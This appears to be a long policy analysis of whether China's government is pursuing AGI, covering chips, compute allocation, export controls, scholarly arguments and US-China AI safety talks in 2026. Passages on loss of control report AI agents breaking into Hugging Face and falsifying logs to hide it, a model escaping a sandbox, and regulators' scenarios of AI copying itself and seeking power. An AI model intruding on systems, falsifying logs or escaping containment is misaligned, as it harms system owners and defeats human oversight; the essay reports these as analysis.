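Company leaders bring their ideas to Washington by testifying to Congress, answering public requests for advice and funding campaigns. Nvidia, Amazon, Meta and others each gave $1 million to Trump's inauguration fund, as did Altman personally. In August 2025 Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, launched a political fund that has raised over $100 million for candidates who favour AI. OpenAI's head of global affairs called the administration "incredibly accessible" in Fox Business' *OpenAI lays out key proposals for Trump admin AI Action Plan*.

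People also move between the industry and government. David Sacks was an investor in several technology companies, Sriram Krishnan had been a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, and Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House science office, had been a managing director at Scale AI. Under Biden, foundations and think tanks that worried about AGI had supplied some of the staff. Officials with industry ties don't always favour AGI, though, since Sacks and Krishnan were both sceptical of it.

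In China, company leaders can't finance an opposing candidate or run television advertisements against a regulator. They advise officials when the Party invites them, and have learned to be careful. In November 2020, the government stopped the stock-market listing of Ant Group, Jack Ma's payments company, days after he criticised financial regulators in a speech. A founder who wants state support has more reason to explain how his model will help with AI+ than to tell the Politburo that its strategy underestimates AGI. Liang Wenfeng can therefore believe in AGI and meet Xi without his view appearing in policy documents.

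### Would more chips change Beijing's mind?

Before October 2022, Chinese companies could buy Nvidia's best chips, and Beijing's AI policy already favoured applications, as its earlier Internet+ policy had. So a shortage of chips can't be the original reason for Beijing's approach. But that period is an imperfect comparison, because hardly any government, including the American one, was thinking about a race to AGI before ChatGPT.

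With abundant chips, Chinese companies would almost certainly train larger models. Their spending has already risen as Chinese chips have become easier to get. In May 2026 Alibaba said it would probably exceed its three-year spending plan, as Deng reported in the South China Morning Post. In November, its chief executive, Eddie Wu, said the company's own chips could already support training very large models and that production would increase in 2027 or 2028.

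The effect on the government is less certain. A supply of good chips would remove one practical obstacle to a national AGI programme, and larger Chinese models might convince officials that scaling works. But more chips wouldn't give officials a reason to think that the first country to reach AGI wins permanently. Beijing's reluctance to let its companies buy some of the Nvidia chips on offer also suggests that it doesn't put more compute above every other goal. American policy could do more than chips to change Beijing's mind. On the podcast, Edelman wondered whether the restrictions had strengthened the nationalist camp in Beijing, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that China may feel compelled to race if the idea of a race becomes widely accepted.

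A shortage could instead have led Beijing to concentrate its chips on one project. China was far poorer when it tested its first atomic bomb in 1964, but its leaders had put scarce scientists and materials into the project because they thought the country needed a bomb. If today's leaders thought the same about AGI, they could order Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance to hand over their best chips to a single laboratory. Transformer finds no concerted move to centralise compute this way.

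Part of the reason may be practical. Chinese data centres use several incompatible types of chip, and Sinolytics' *Chasing artificial general intelligence* (2025) describes a national computing network held back by technical fragmentation, mismatched power supplies and inefficient institutions. Officials would also have to choose a laboratory to support, and in 2023 few would have chosen DeepSeek, then a new company owned by a hedge fund.

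Concentrating computing power would also take it away from people already using AI. BOFIT (2026), the Bank of Finland's research institute on emerging economies, reports that Chinese models were processing about 140 trillion tokens (pieces of text) a day in March, up from around 100 billion at the start of 2024. The chips processing them can't train a giant model at the same time, so a crash programme would slow the spread of AI through the economy that Beijing has promised. A government that expected AGI to decide the rivalry would probably accept that slowdown. Beijing has accepted large costs to build its own chip industry, but it has shown no public sign of accepting a slowdown in AI use.

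## The contrary view that Beijing is pursuing AGI

Chan's puzzle largely disappears if Beijing is already pursuing AGI and most outsiders have failed to notice. Three American researchers argue roughly this. Matthew Johnson's October 2025 article for the Jamestown Foundation bases its case on policy documents, while William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang of Georgetown's CSET rely more on evidence from state-funded Chinese institutes and projects. All three accept that China is spreading AI through its economy, but they don't think this shows a lack of interest in AGI.

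### Johnson's two pillars

Johnson describes a strategy with two "inseparable pillars". One is frontier research, which would give China a general intelligence that China itself controls. The other is diffusion, which brings growth and so helps the Party justify its rule. The two support each other. When a steelworks pays to use an Alibaba model, for example, Alibaba has more to spend on the next one, and a better model attracts more customers.

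If he is right, Beijing's targets for using AI in factories are not evidence that Beijing is uninterested in AGI. That point is sound, because an organization can pursue both. Microsoft, for example, sells office assistants and has also put billions of dollars into OpenAI.

Johnson links his pillars through what Chinese officials call the 新型举国体制, or "new national system". The state builds computing centres, funds research and sets standards, and companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance turn the results into products. He therefore treats a founder's ambitions as part of a state project. When Eddie Wu of Alibaba called AGI a certainty and superintelligence the ultimate goal, Johnson took this as a sign that the "Party-state" considers general intelligence attainable and necessary.

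Wu's words are weak evidence of the government's aims. Chinese companies adjust their plans to please the government, but that doesn't mean the government shares all of their aims. Wu also had cloud services to sell. If his words reflected official thinking, one would expect similar language in an official text, but the State Council's AI+ plan, issued the month before, doesn't mention AGI.

### How much depends on translation

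In June 2025 the industry ministry told officials to plan for both 通用大模型 ("general large models") and 行业专用大模型 ("industry-specific large models"). Johnson concluded that China had written AGI into the "operating system" of its industrial strategy. But the ministry was using "general" in contrast to "industry-specific", and both kinds of model already existed. A general large model is something like Alibaba's Qwen, which can draft a letter or write a program, while an industry-specific one might only check X-rays of welds.

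Johnson similarly reads AGI into the Party's later use of 新一代人工智能 ("new-generation AI") because the State Council's 2017 plan of that name included theories of general AI among its research topics. He interprets Xi's remarks of April 2025 accordingly. But a plan can include research on general AI without having AGI as its goal.

Johnson describes AI+ in terms of AGI, although the policy does not use the term. He writes that the State Council effectively made "applied AGI" a national benchmark, though its targets are for smart devices and agents. The State Council also wants 智能原生企业, companies built around AI from the start. Johnson says their logic is "rooted in general intelligence", but the Chinese phrase does not indicate how general the intelligence is.

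He is also inconsistent about 2017. He quotes a phrase from the plan containing 通用人工智能 as evidence that AGI was an early research target, then writes that policy in 2017 and 2018 stopped short of using the term.

In their interview with Kuo, Hannas and Chang described their finding that Chinese writers use 通用人工智能 and "AGI" interchangeably. That finding doesn't support these readings, because it concerns a different term from "general large models" or "new-generation AI".

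Even without them, some evidence supports Johnson's view, including Beijing's municipal measures, Shanghai's call for AGI research and a centre for AGI software that the Chinese Academy of Sciences opened in 2024. He was also right about the direction of policy, since the Five-Year Plan released five months after his article included an instruction for officials to explore paths to general AI. However, the Plan's separate treatment of general large models counts against his reading of that term.

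Johnson also expected Beijing to set more prescriptive targets for compute and model capability, but the Plan's cautious clauses on computing clusters and general AI contain no such targets.

### The institutes and Wuhan

An institute's research programme shows what it is trying to build more reliably than its name does. Hannas and colleagues identify two main blocs of state-funded AGI research in China. One centres on the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, and the other links Peking University, Tsinghua University and Song-Chun Zhu's Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence. Both have a branch in the same development zone in Wuhan.

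In 2021 the Institute of Automation announced with Huawei that its goal there was 自主可控通用人工智能, general AI that China could develop and control independently. The institute set up a laboratory, Wuhan AI Research, with a planned staff of 200. The laboratory's main model, Zidong Taichu, handles several kinds of data and had 100 billion parameters by late 2024, according to its developers. They want it to be "evolvable", meaning that it would keep learning from the factories and offices that use it. By September 2024 the city's AI computing centre was serving about 300 companies.

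Zhu is chief scientist of the other branch, which Peking University established in November 2022. His group's "social simulator" combines data about individuals, groups and public services to create a virtual city. Each simulated resident is an AI agent with its own needs and values. The researchers change something, such as a policy, and watch how millions of agents respond to it and one another. The researchers hope these interactions will make the agents more intelligent. Hannas and colleagues add that the values developers build into the agents also serve the Party, because they influence what the agents explore and what they learn from it.

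Some of the support also comes from the national government. In January 2025 the National Natural Science Foundation, China's main funder of basic research, published a guide for AGI projects. The foundation asked for realistic simulations with many interacting agents, much like Wuhan's, and for a "humanlike cognitive learning framework" in which machines learn by perceiving their surroundings and acting on them. A machine that learns about the world as a person does is close to AGI, whatever it is called. The guide is the best evidence in CSET's case because it comes from a central government body and describes AGI itself.

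CSET's paper also cites a March 2024 newspaper report in which Wu Zhaohui, then a vice-minister of science, called for exploring general AI by multiple paths (多路径探索通用人工智能发展). The Five-Year Plan's clause, written two years later, uses almost the same words. Its drafters may therefore have been adopting an idea the science ministry already held, and they probably had approaches like Zhu's in mind as well as large models.

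The amounts of computing power are modest, though. Wuhan's AI computing centre had reached 400 petaflops by September 2024 (one petaflop is a thousand trillion calculations a second). An Nvidia H100 performs at about one petaflop at the precision usually used for training, so the centre is equivalent to about 400 H100s if it measures its capacity in the same way. The whole city was expected to have 30 exaflops in 2025, equal to about 30,000 H100s and less than a third of one large American cluster. That capacity is split among several centres, and some of it goes to work such as gene sequencing.

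Hannas and colleagues could object to this comparison because Zhu's approach is meant to need less data and computing power. That is fair, and it means that a small budget doesn't prove a lack of belief, but it leaves them with little evidence of urgency. Their paper says that the two countries are racing to build AGI and that China's government shares that goal. The institutes are much better evidence of the goal than of a race.

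The city also has reasons to want the simulator that don't depend on AGI. Zhu has said it could help officials manage huge cities, give early warning of problems and monitor people's movements. Hannas and colleagues expect Beijing to deploy the system elsewhere if it shows promise, since national programmes in China often begin as local demonstrations. But it would still be hard to tell whether the other cities were helping to build AGI or buying better surveillance.

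### Nvidia's H200 chips

How Beijing uses scarce resources should be better evidence of its priorities than the names of its institutes. Chan offered three indicators of a state sprint to AGI: importing as many of Nvidia's H200 chips as possible, taking central control of computing power and steering Chinese companies away from open-weight models.

China has a clear reason to buy the H200, a version of the H100 with more and faster memory. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) reports that Chinese engineers who use Huawei's chips said they were about two generations behind the best foreign ones. One engineer rated Huawei's chips below the H100. Yet Beijing hesitated when Trump allowed the sales. Reuters reported in mid-January 2026 that Chinese customs authorities were refusing to let H200s in, and two weeks later that Beijing had approved a first batch for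 a few large companies. It is unclear how many reached China after that.

Beijing's hesitation over buying Nvidia chips counts against a sprint to AGI, but it has other explanations. Orders that go to Nvidia don't go to Huawei, which needs customers to improve its chips and software. Washington could also stop the sales again at any time. A government that expected AGI in fifteen years might well protect its own chip industry for that reason and accept slower progress in the meantime. Chan's indicator is therefore better evidence of how urgently Beijing is pursuing AGI than of whether it is pursuing AGI at all.

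H200 imports had also become a less useful sign by the summer. In their report on July's World AI Conference in Shanghai, Graylin and colleagues found that leading Chinese laboratories still did most of their training on Nvidia's newer Blackwell-class chips, which they accessed through partners abroad. A company that can rent Blackwell chips in Southeast Asia has less reason to press for permission to import H200s.

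The US Commerce Department's November limits on renting chips abroad to Chinese laboratories may make Beijing's stance on chip purchases a useful indicator again. If the laboratories lose access to the best chips abroad and Beijing still discourages them from buying H200s, that will be strong evidence that it is not racing to build AGI.

### Who controls the compute

A sprint to AGI would probably involve gathering China's best chips into a few huge clusters and deciding centrally who could use them. In early 2025 China was doing neither. The sceptic in ChinaTalk's debate cited an estimate that China would add more than a million AI chips in 2024, enough for several clusters of 100,000, but said that owners had scattered them among small and often underused sites. State money was also spread widely. In January 2025 the Bank of China announced 1 trillion yuan (about $140 billion) of support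 for AI over five years, intended for robotics, new materials and biomanufacturing as well as chips and data centres.

The state has become more involved since then. Graylin and colleagues say that the government is working with Huawei, other chip designers and SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, to allocate SMIC's most advanced production capacity. Deciding which chips SMIC makes would also give the government some say over which laboratories get them. They also report that DeepSeek is now partly state-owned and that its valuation depends in part on expected long-term state support. Central and local governments want shares in other AI start-ups, but companies with plans abroad often resist because foreign customers may distrust a state-owned supplier.

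These changes are consistent with the start of a sprint toward AGI, but also with a government managing a shortage of advanced chips. Phones and servers need these chips as well as AI laboratories, so someone has to ration them. A stake in DeepSeek could be a way to share in a national success or to monitor the company.

The likely buyers of Huawei's newest computer suggest that Beijing is not racing to build AGI. The Atlas 950 SuperPoD connects up to 8,192 chips so that they work almost like one machine, and Huawei planned to offer the full version in the last quarter of 2026. Paul Triolo, who co-wrote the conference report, expects the first users to be Huawei itself, state-backed clouds, telephone companies and other state firms. He thinks independent laboratories with reliable access to Nvidia chips will wait. If Beijing were directing a race to AGI, it could insist that the best Chinese-made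 machines go to DeepSeek or Moonshot first.

Beijing also can't allocate chips owned by data centres in other countries. As long as Chinese laboratories do their most important training abroad, central control of compute can only be partial.

### Export limits on advanced models

Of Chan's three indicators, Beijing's treatment of open-weight models has changed the most since February 2026.

The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (July 2026) reported that Chinese authorities had discussed limits on foreign access with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. The talks covered open-weight models and unreleased models, according to Outlook India's *China Mulls AI Export Controls as Tech Race With US Intensifies*, which relied on Reuters. Officials suggested punishing the theft or leaking of AI technology under national security law, and discussed limiting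 who could invest in AI start-ups. They had also investigated several start-ups, including Manus, for possible breaches of export rules.

Yet when Alvin Graylin spoke to the heads of Chinese laboratories in Shanghai that month, they told him the government had not pressured them to close their models. He thought either the laboratories had not yet heard about the policy, or officials disagreed about it, or the planned restriction was narrower than a general move to closed models.

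The draft rules that followed fit the last possibility best. On 16 October the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to China's list of prohibited and restricted exports. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) summarises the proposal. A company would need a licence to export the weights, source code or architecture of a model that meets any one of three conditions:

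- its training used at least 10^26 calculations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros);
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters;
- it ranks in the world's top ten for certain abilities.

If an H100 sustains 400 trillion calculations a second during training, a cluster of 100,000 would need about 29 days to reach 10^26 calculations. Wuhan's state-backed model has 100 billion parameters, just a twentieth of the number that would require a licence, though a model's size is only a rough guide to its ability.

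The ministries would ban some exports, including models trained on what China classes as "core data" and high-performance agents for defence systems. Jincheng Tongda & Neal, a Beijing law firm, points out that the licensing rules would cover training methods and important checkpoints (versions of a model saved partway through training) as well as finished models. It also cites the commerce ministry's assurance that companies could still export most AI technology freely.

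Technology that is already public would be exempt. People abroad could still use a restricted model through an app or over the internet, but a company would need a licence to install the model on foreign servers. The ministries also proposed "automatic authorization" for open-source releases. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) reports that a commerce ministry spokesperson said clearance would be immediate once a company filed. Alex Colville of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute was less sure what this would mean in practice, and thought the new requirements could delay or prevent deals with foreign cloud companies.

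Under these rules Beijing could keep allowing open releases while gaining an easy way to stop them. Officials would know when a company was about to publish a leading model, and they could tighten automatic approval if they later changed their minds. Since 16 October companies have already had to register with the commerce ministry before exporting any technology on the proposed list. The licensing rules were still a proposal on 3 December, when Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) appeared.

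A race to AGI is only one possible reason for the rules. The same list includes methods for making solar panels and certain gene therapies, so the ministries may want to protect industries in which China is strong. Chinese analysts quoted in Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) said that a country that now exports technology as well as importing it has to stop its core technologies from leaking.

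Officials were also worried about computer security. Two of Reuters' sources said they feared the United States could use Anthropic's Mythos model to find weaknesses in Chinese software, and the draft list includes AI that discovers such weaknesses. Retaliation may also be a motive, since Washington had barred foreigners from using Mythos in June.

The proposal closely resembles an American rule. The Biden administration, in its last days in January 2025, announced export controls on the weights of models trained with at least 10^26 calculations, exempting open-weight models. Trump's Commerce Department abandoned the rule before companies had to comply. Some of the people behind Biden's chip policy took AGI seriously, so the resemblance could mean that Beijing is starting to do the same, but the Chinese ministries may also have just borrowed a convenient number.

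Xi's own statements still favour openness. Kristy Loke, another of Graylin's co-authors, reads his July speech in Shanghai as a long-term commitment to sharing AI and an implicit rejection of the idea that a lead of a few months is decisive. She expected narrow prohibitions rather than a blanket ban on open models, which is close to what the ministries proposed in October. But Xi was also trying to persuade other countries to join a new Chinese-led AI organisation, so he would have had little reason to mention export controls.

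Beijing still accepts open-weight models, but it has begun to treat the best ones as assets worth guarding. This counts against the claim that Chinese leaders don't mind who has the most advanced AI, because a government that expected everyone to catch up soon would gain little from a licensing system for model weights.

### Researchers and regulators

The best researchers are even scarcer than the best chips, and a government racing to build AGI would want to keep them at home. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. The Information reported soon afterwards that some DeepSeek employees had to hand in their passports.

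These reports are only weak evidence of a race to AGI. According to the Journal, officials feared that travellers might reveal secrets, or that America might detain an executive as a bargaining chip, as they believed had happened in 2018 when Canada arrested Huawei's finance chief at Washington's request. Chinese authorities also hold the passports of many ordinary officials and employees of state companies. The authorities would have reason to restrict travel by DeepSeek's engineers even if they valued the company only for its cheap chatbots.

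The government's handling of new products suggests that it was not in a hurry, at least at first. ChinaTalk's sceptic recalls that Baidu demonstrated its Ernie chatbot in March 2023 but had to wait months for new regulations and a licence before offering it to the public. Later applicants also waited several months. These delays are better evidence about chatbots than about AGI research, since a company can keep training its next model while it waits for permission to release the last one.

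### Could there be a secret programme?

Outsiders can at least partly observe all three of Chan's indicators. Ding Xuexiang, the vice-premier who leads the Party's science and technology commission, says that China will not "blindly follow trends" or compete without restraint. But his statement is not reassuring if Chinese officials play down their interest in AGI, as the believer in ChinaTalk's debate suspects.

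China has run secret technology programmes before. In the 1950s and 1960s it developed nuclear weapons and a satellite through a national effort known as "two bombs, one satellite". ChinaTalk notes that Xi has praised this kind of mobilisation in general terms but had not applied it to AGI by early 2025.

A secret AGI programme would need a great deal of electricity, but perhaps not enough to be noticed. A cluster of 100,000 H100 chips, including cooling, uses roughly 150 megawatts, about half of one per cent of the capacity of China's data centres. Satellites can find large buildings, as they found the laser facility in Mianyang, but a data centre that trains an advanced model looks much like one used for ordinary storage.

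Chips would be harder to hide. The programme could hardly rent them abroad, because the owner or the American government might notice. It would have to use smuggled Nvidia chips or a larger number of Huawei chips, and Chinese companies would probably notice if tens of thousands of either disappeared from the market. But those companies already complain about shortages, so an outsider might not be able to tell whether the programme was making them worse.

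A secret Chinese AGI project may be easiest to detect through the people working on it. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, concluded that they were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin to say so. Many of China's best AI researchers publish papers and move between well-known companies, so colleagues would soon start to talk if several dozen of them went quiet at once. Such silence is becoming a less reliable sign, because companies increasingly withhold their research for commercial reasons.

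Even good intelligence can miss details. American satellites photographed the preparations for China's first nuclear test in 1964, and the secretary of state said more than two weeks beforehand that a test might be coming. But American experts expected a plutonium bomb, and learned only from the fallout that China had used uranium. Hannas and colleagues think the West is worse at following Chinese AI. They argue that DeepSeek's sudden rise showed that the United States and its allies have no reliable way to track China's progress, even though DeepSeek had been publishing its work.

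Nobody outside China can therefore rule out a small secret programme. Unlike the bomb-makers, it would have to compete with private companies working in the open. A programme small enough to hide would probably have less computing power than Alibaba or ByteDance, so it would need much better ideas to get ahead of them.

An easier option for Beijing is to let the companies compete, as it does now, and take control only if one of them builds something too valuable to share. Until then, outsiders would find little evidence of a programme, because it would consist only of the government's power to step in. The government already has that power over DeepSeek as a part-owner, and will have it over more companies if the October rules take effect.

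## Loss of control and the two governments' talks in 2026

Chinese regulators have been planning since 2024 for AI that escapes human control, even though the country's economic plans hardly mention AGI. AI that could compete with people for power would have to be something like AGI, so the regulators' safety documents suggest that part of the Chinese state thinks such AI is possible. But the government may not expect it soon, and even if it does, it may still refuse to slow down.

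### What the regulators wrote

An AI safety framework issued in September 2024 under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration was the first to describe AI escaping human control, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. The drafters could not rule out that AI would obtain outside resources on its own, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power, and so compete with humans for control. The 2025 version, quoted in Mint, adds a sudden, unexpected leap in intelligence at the start of this sequence. This brings the scenario closer to an intelligence explosion, though the passage doesn't attribute the leap to recursive self-improvement or any other cause.

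The 2025 framework also added the principle 可信应用、防范失控 ("trusted application, preventing loss of control"). An expert commentary on the regulator's website later explained that the principle meant guarding against risks to humanity's survival, and referred to AI "breaking loose". In the 2026 update, published on 14 September, the regulator wrote that AI was increasingly able to carry out tasks for people, interact with the physical world and deceive. The update is therefore partly about current systems, which already do all of these things to some degree.

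Chinese speakers use 失控 ("loss of control") for a skidding car as well as a machine takeover. In May 2026 the regulator and other agencies issued guidelines on AI agents that list "operational loss of control" as a security risk, along with poisoned data and manipulated algorithms. Under the guidelines, developers must get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents, and users should keep the final say over agents' decisions. The guidelines could apply to an agent that cancels the wrong hotel bookings. Counting every official use of 失控 would therefore exaggerate Beijing's fear of a takeover, much as counting uses of 通用人工智能 can exaggerate its interest in AGI.

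### A horse that must run fast and steadily

In his July 2026 speech in Shanghai, as translated in ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*, Xi asked for great attention to AI's "endogenous and derivative risks", roughly those from the technology itself and those from its use. He called for monitoring, early warning and emergency response so that AI "always remains under human control". He also opposed countries stretching the idea of national security too far in AI, which Mint took as a jab at the chip controls.

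Xi also compared AI to a 千里马, a legendary horse that can run a thousand li (about 500 kilometres) in a day, and said it must run both fast and steadily, which let Party writers emphasise either speed or steadiness. Two days later a commentator on *Qiushi*'s website called stability without speed stagnation and the reverse reckless. The risks the commentator listed were biased algorithms, information bubbles and the misuse of data, none of which requires AI to escape human control.

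In August, Chen Bailiang and Li Minrong, two researchers at a Party theory centre in Fujian, mentioned loss of control in People's Daily and wanted better measures to prevent it. But they also described global AI as increasingly "winner takes all" (赢者通吃) and warned that a country one step slower may lose the initiative (慢一步就可能处于被动). They were referring to users and developers getting locked into one company's products, which is very different from gaining a decisive advantage through AGI. Even so, the passage fits badly with the idea that China sees AI as a technology nobody wins.

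An American accident in July gave these writers a concrete example. During a safety exercise, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and falsified logs to try to hide what they had done. Meng Fanzhe stressed in People's Daily that the models had carried out the whole intrusion without instructions, and concluded that safety governance had not kept up with the technology.

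Meng's other conclusion, that open models make AI safer because more people can look for hidden problems, suited China better. Hugging Face's engineers had used Zhipu's open-weight GLM-5.2 to analyse the attack because safety restrictions stopped several closed models from helping. Open models do help with defensive work, but anyone can also modify one and pass it on with little oversight. Chinese models can evade controls too. In August, Moonshot's Kimi K3 got around a sandbox, a sealed-off test environment, at Britain's AI Security Institute.

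### The *Qiushi* article on an "intelligence explosion"

According to jacquesthibs's summary, an article in *Qiushi* on 16 November warned that in an intelligence explosion (智能爆发), AI could develop goals that conflict with what people expect of it and threaten human survival. The article went further than anything Xi has said in public.

"Intelligence explosion" is probably the better translation of 智能爆发 here, because the rest of the warning is about a threat to survival, which a boom in AI products wouldn't pose. 智能 means "intelligence", and 爆发 is the word for a volcanic eruption or the outbreak of an epidemic. The looser "intelligence burst" is also possible, since business writers use 爆发 for sudden growth in a market, and a more literal Chinese equivalent of "intelligence explosion" would be 智能爆炸, which uses the word for a bomb going off. The phrase alone does not show whether the writer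 meant recursive self-improvement or just very rapid progress.

Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment calls the passage the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. The outlet matters because the commentary on the cyberspace regulator's website had already mentioned threats to human survival, but worrying about such things is part of the regulator's job. Officials in every part of the Party read *Qiushi*, and most of them have no professional reason to think about AI takeover.

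The journal's recent articles don't follow a single line, which is a reason for caution. In May, Yu Xiaohui, who heads a research academy under the industry ministry, wrote in *Qiushi* about the frontier of AI and the competition over it as a strategic question for China. In June, Yang Jianlei rejected much of what the November article takes seriously, in a piece for *Hongqi Wengao*, another Party theory journal. He described AI as a general-purpose technology and a tool of production, with no will or consciousness of its own. He warned that panic about machines replacing people could lead to strategic misjudgement.

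This supports the more cautious reading of the November article, that it expresses the journal's own view. As jacquesthibs notes, the article also doesn't call for slowing down. It is probably best understood as permission. An official who wants to raise the risk of extinction in a meeting can now cite the Party's main theory journal, which is a change from June, but nobody has ordered that official to do anything about the risk.

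The material published over the next two weeks was mixed. On 26 November, Study Times, the Central Party School's newspaper, ran a front-page article by Fu Xiaoqiang, president of the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a think tank linked to the security services. According to Hoje Macau's *Segurança Nacional* (2026), he wrote that technology was advancing faster than institutions and urged officials to prepare for the worst case. But the threats he described were mostly deepfakes, manipulation of public opinion and cyberattacks that set off chain reactions through the economy. He proposed a national network that would use AI to detect risks, along with faster legislation and stronger central Party leadership.

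At the end of the month, Global Times published *The real reason why US media is freaking out over China’s AI*, which mocked a New York Times opinion piece predicting that China would panic about AI. The newspaper described public discussion in China as "notably more clear-eyed" than the American debate over whether to "arbitrarily slow" development. A Party newspaper would probably not have written this ten days after *Qiushi*'s warning if that warning had announced a change of policy.

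### Why American warnings meet distrust

Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, is more worried about American AI that works as intended than about AI that escapes human control. In an essay published in the cyberspace regulator's magazine on the weekend of 12 September, he described dangers that included threats to Party rule, critical infrastructure, data and the armed forces, especially if foreign adversaries exploited AI. He named Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as serious risks to Chinese infrastructure. In a passage translated by ChinaTalk, he also accused "certain countries" of using national security as an excuse to restrict exports and build closed systems.

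ChinaTalk reads the essay as restating the view that the Party's political security comes before everything else. Puel (2026), in *La grande peur de Xi face à l'IA*, similarly describes China's AI race as inseparable from the need to preserve Party control. In Beijing, "AI under human control" can therefore mean that people should be able to stop any AI system, which an American safety researcher would support, or that the right people should be in charge of AI.

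That same weekend, Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for the industry to pace the development of the most advanced AI. He also wrote that a Chinese lead would "pose grave danger" and that the United States should keep its chip controls and other measures to slow China. The following Monday, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman dismissed American calls to slow down as "fearmongering" and part of a Cold War playbook for holding back a rival. This reaction is understandable, since Amodei had combined his call for caution with support for measures against China.

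Chinese commentators also suspect commercial motives. In June, Anthropic warned about recursive self-improvement and called for laboratories and governments to slow or briefly pause frontier research together. *AI造AI！巨头预警的递归自我提升到底是什么？*, an article from the Chinese technology website 天极网, pointed out that the company had just filed confidentially to sell shares at a valuation of $965 billion. In February, Anthropic had also dropped its promise to pause training if it could not control the risks.

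These are fair reasons to doubt a company's motives, but the danger could still be real. As the same article explains, if each AI system trains the next, a small flaw in one system's goals can pass to its successor and grow, while the cycle becomes too fast for people to check. The writer concedes that the industry needed the reminder, whoever gave it.

ChinaTalk attributes the distrust to how analysts in Beijing judge American motives. They read the same papers and posts as their American counterparts, but look for motives in company accounts and opinion polls, and tend to expect a coordinated plot against China. They therefore underestimate how sincerely many Americans believe what they say. When the article's author told a well-informed Chinese acquaintance that Amodei simply wants democracies to control a very powerful technology, the man found this almost too simple to be true.

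Chinese engineers used to feel closer to their American colleagues, and some now feel betrayed. Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek, wrote in a widely read September blog post that he expected AI to match his own specialist programming within six months to a year. He kept working on AI because other companies would build the same thing if he stopped. His great fear was that Anthropic would control the most advanced AI, which he compared to Hitler getting the atomic bomb first. Liu thinks powerful AI is close and that the first to own it could dominate everyone else. Much of the American argument for racing is the same, except that Liu sees the Americans as the threat. He speaks for himself, not for DeepSeek or the Chinese government.

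Some engineers at leading Chinese laboratories also told reporters that an existential threat seemed remote while they trailed the Americans by months or more. Qian suggested to Mint that people at American laboratories may see more dangerous behaviour because their models are more advanced. If so, the difference may not last, since Chinese developers usually reach the same level of ability within about a year.

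Other Chinese scientists and companies already take the risk seriously. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* discusses the views of Huang Tiejun, Zhou Bowen and Zhang Bo on AI safety, and argues that such people influence policy by supplying ideas that officials draw on. In July, Fudan University published a report on ethics in the "age of superintelligence" (超级智能时代), with both Yan Hongxiu and Liu Yongmou among its advisers. The same month, Tang Jie of Zhipu told employees that the company would spend two years on AI that improves itself. He also promised "extreme safety governance", including billions of dollars to understand how AI makes its decisions. A promise of that size suggests he does not see the warnings as only American propaganda.

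### The September dialogue and its two names

Officials agreed on practical talks despite this distrust. After Xi's visit to Washington in late September, the White House announced a channel for reporting serious incidents and a regular dialogue about AI's "risks and benefits", with the next meeting due by November. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to tell the other.

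In an international action plan published in July, China's planning agency, too, had proposed sharing information about AI safety and cooperating in emergencies, according to HK01's *2026世界人工智能大會｜中國AI的開放邏輯* (2026).

The governments could not agree on what to call the subject. The White House announced the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and claimed that both leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). CNA's *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (2026) quotes China's foreign ministry as saying that it "attaches importance" to Trump's choice of term, but Beijing calls the talks the AI dialogue. The Chinese scholar Jiang Yuhao argued more bluntly that a new name would do nothing about AI's failure to raise productivity outside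 the technology industry, according to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'* (2026).

Beijing had a practical reason to keep the old name. Chinese scholars use 超级智能, the obvious translation of "super intelligence", for superintelligence in the older sense, as in the title of the Fudan report. A Chinese official who adopted the term would seem to be announcing that such AI had arrived.

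Paul Triolo told VOA that one likely trigger for using the channel would be an AI agent breaking into websites or other systems in either country, as OpenAI's agents had done at Hugging Face. Chan expected the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Without a warning, the victim's government might mistake such an accident for a deliberate attack and retaliate.

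Triolo said that before the channel can work, each government would need its own system for making companies report serious incidents, since it can't pass on what it doesn't know. The two governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be to report, and probably appoint technical staff to handle the messages. Each would also want to avoid revealing its own weaknesses. An honest report that an AI agent has escaped from a Chinese laboratory, for example, might tell American intelligence a lot about what that laboratory is building.

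Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the September results might be about as much as the current relationship could produce. In his view, China is behind but close enough to believe it can catch up, which makes cooperation harder. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown's CSET wanted the November talks just to start a conversation about how each country sees the risks.

### What the leaders agreed in Shenzhen

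Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen on 19 November, but the two governments have described different agreements. Trump told reporters the next day that they had agreed to "do some joint guardrails". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was more specific in an interview reported in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He said that people "should always be involved in any military decisions" AI makes, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions.

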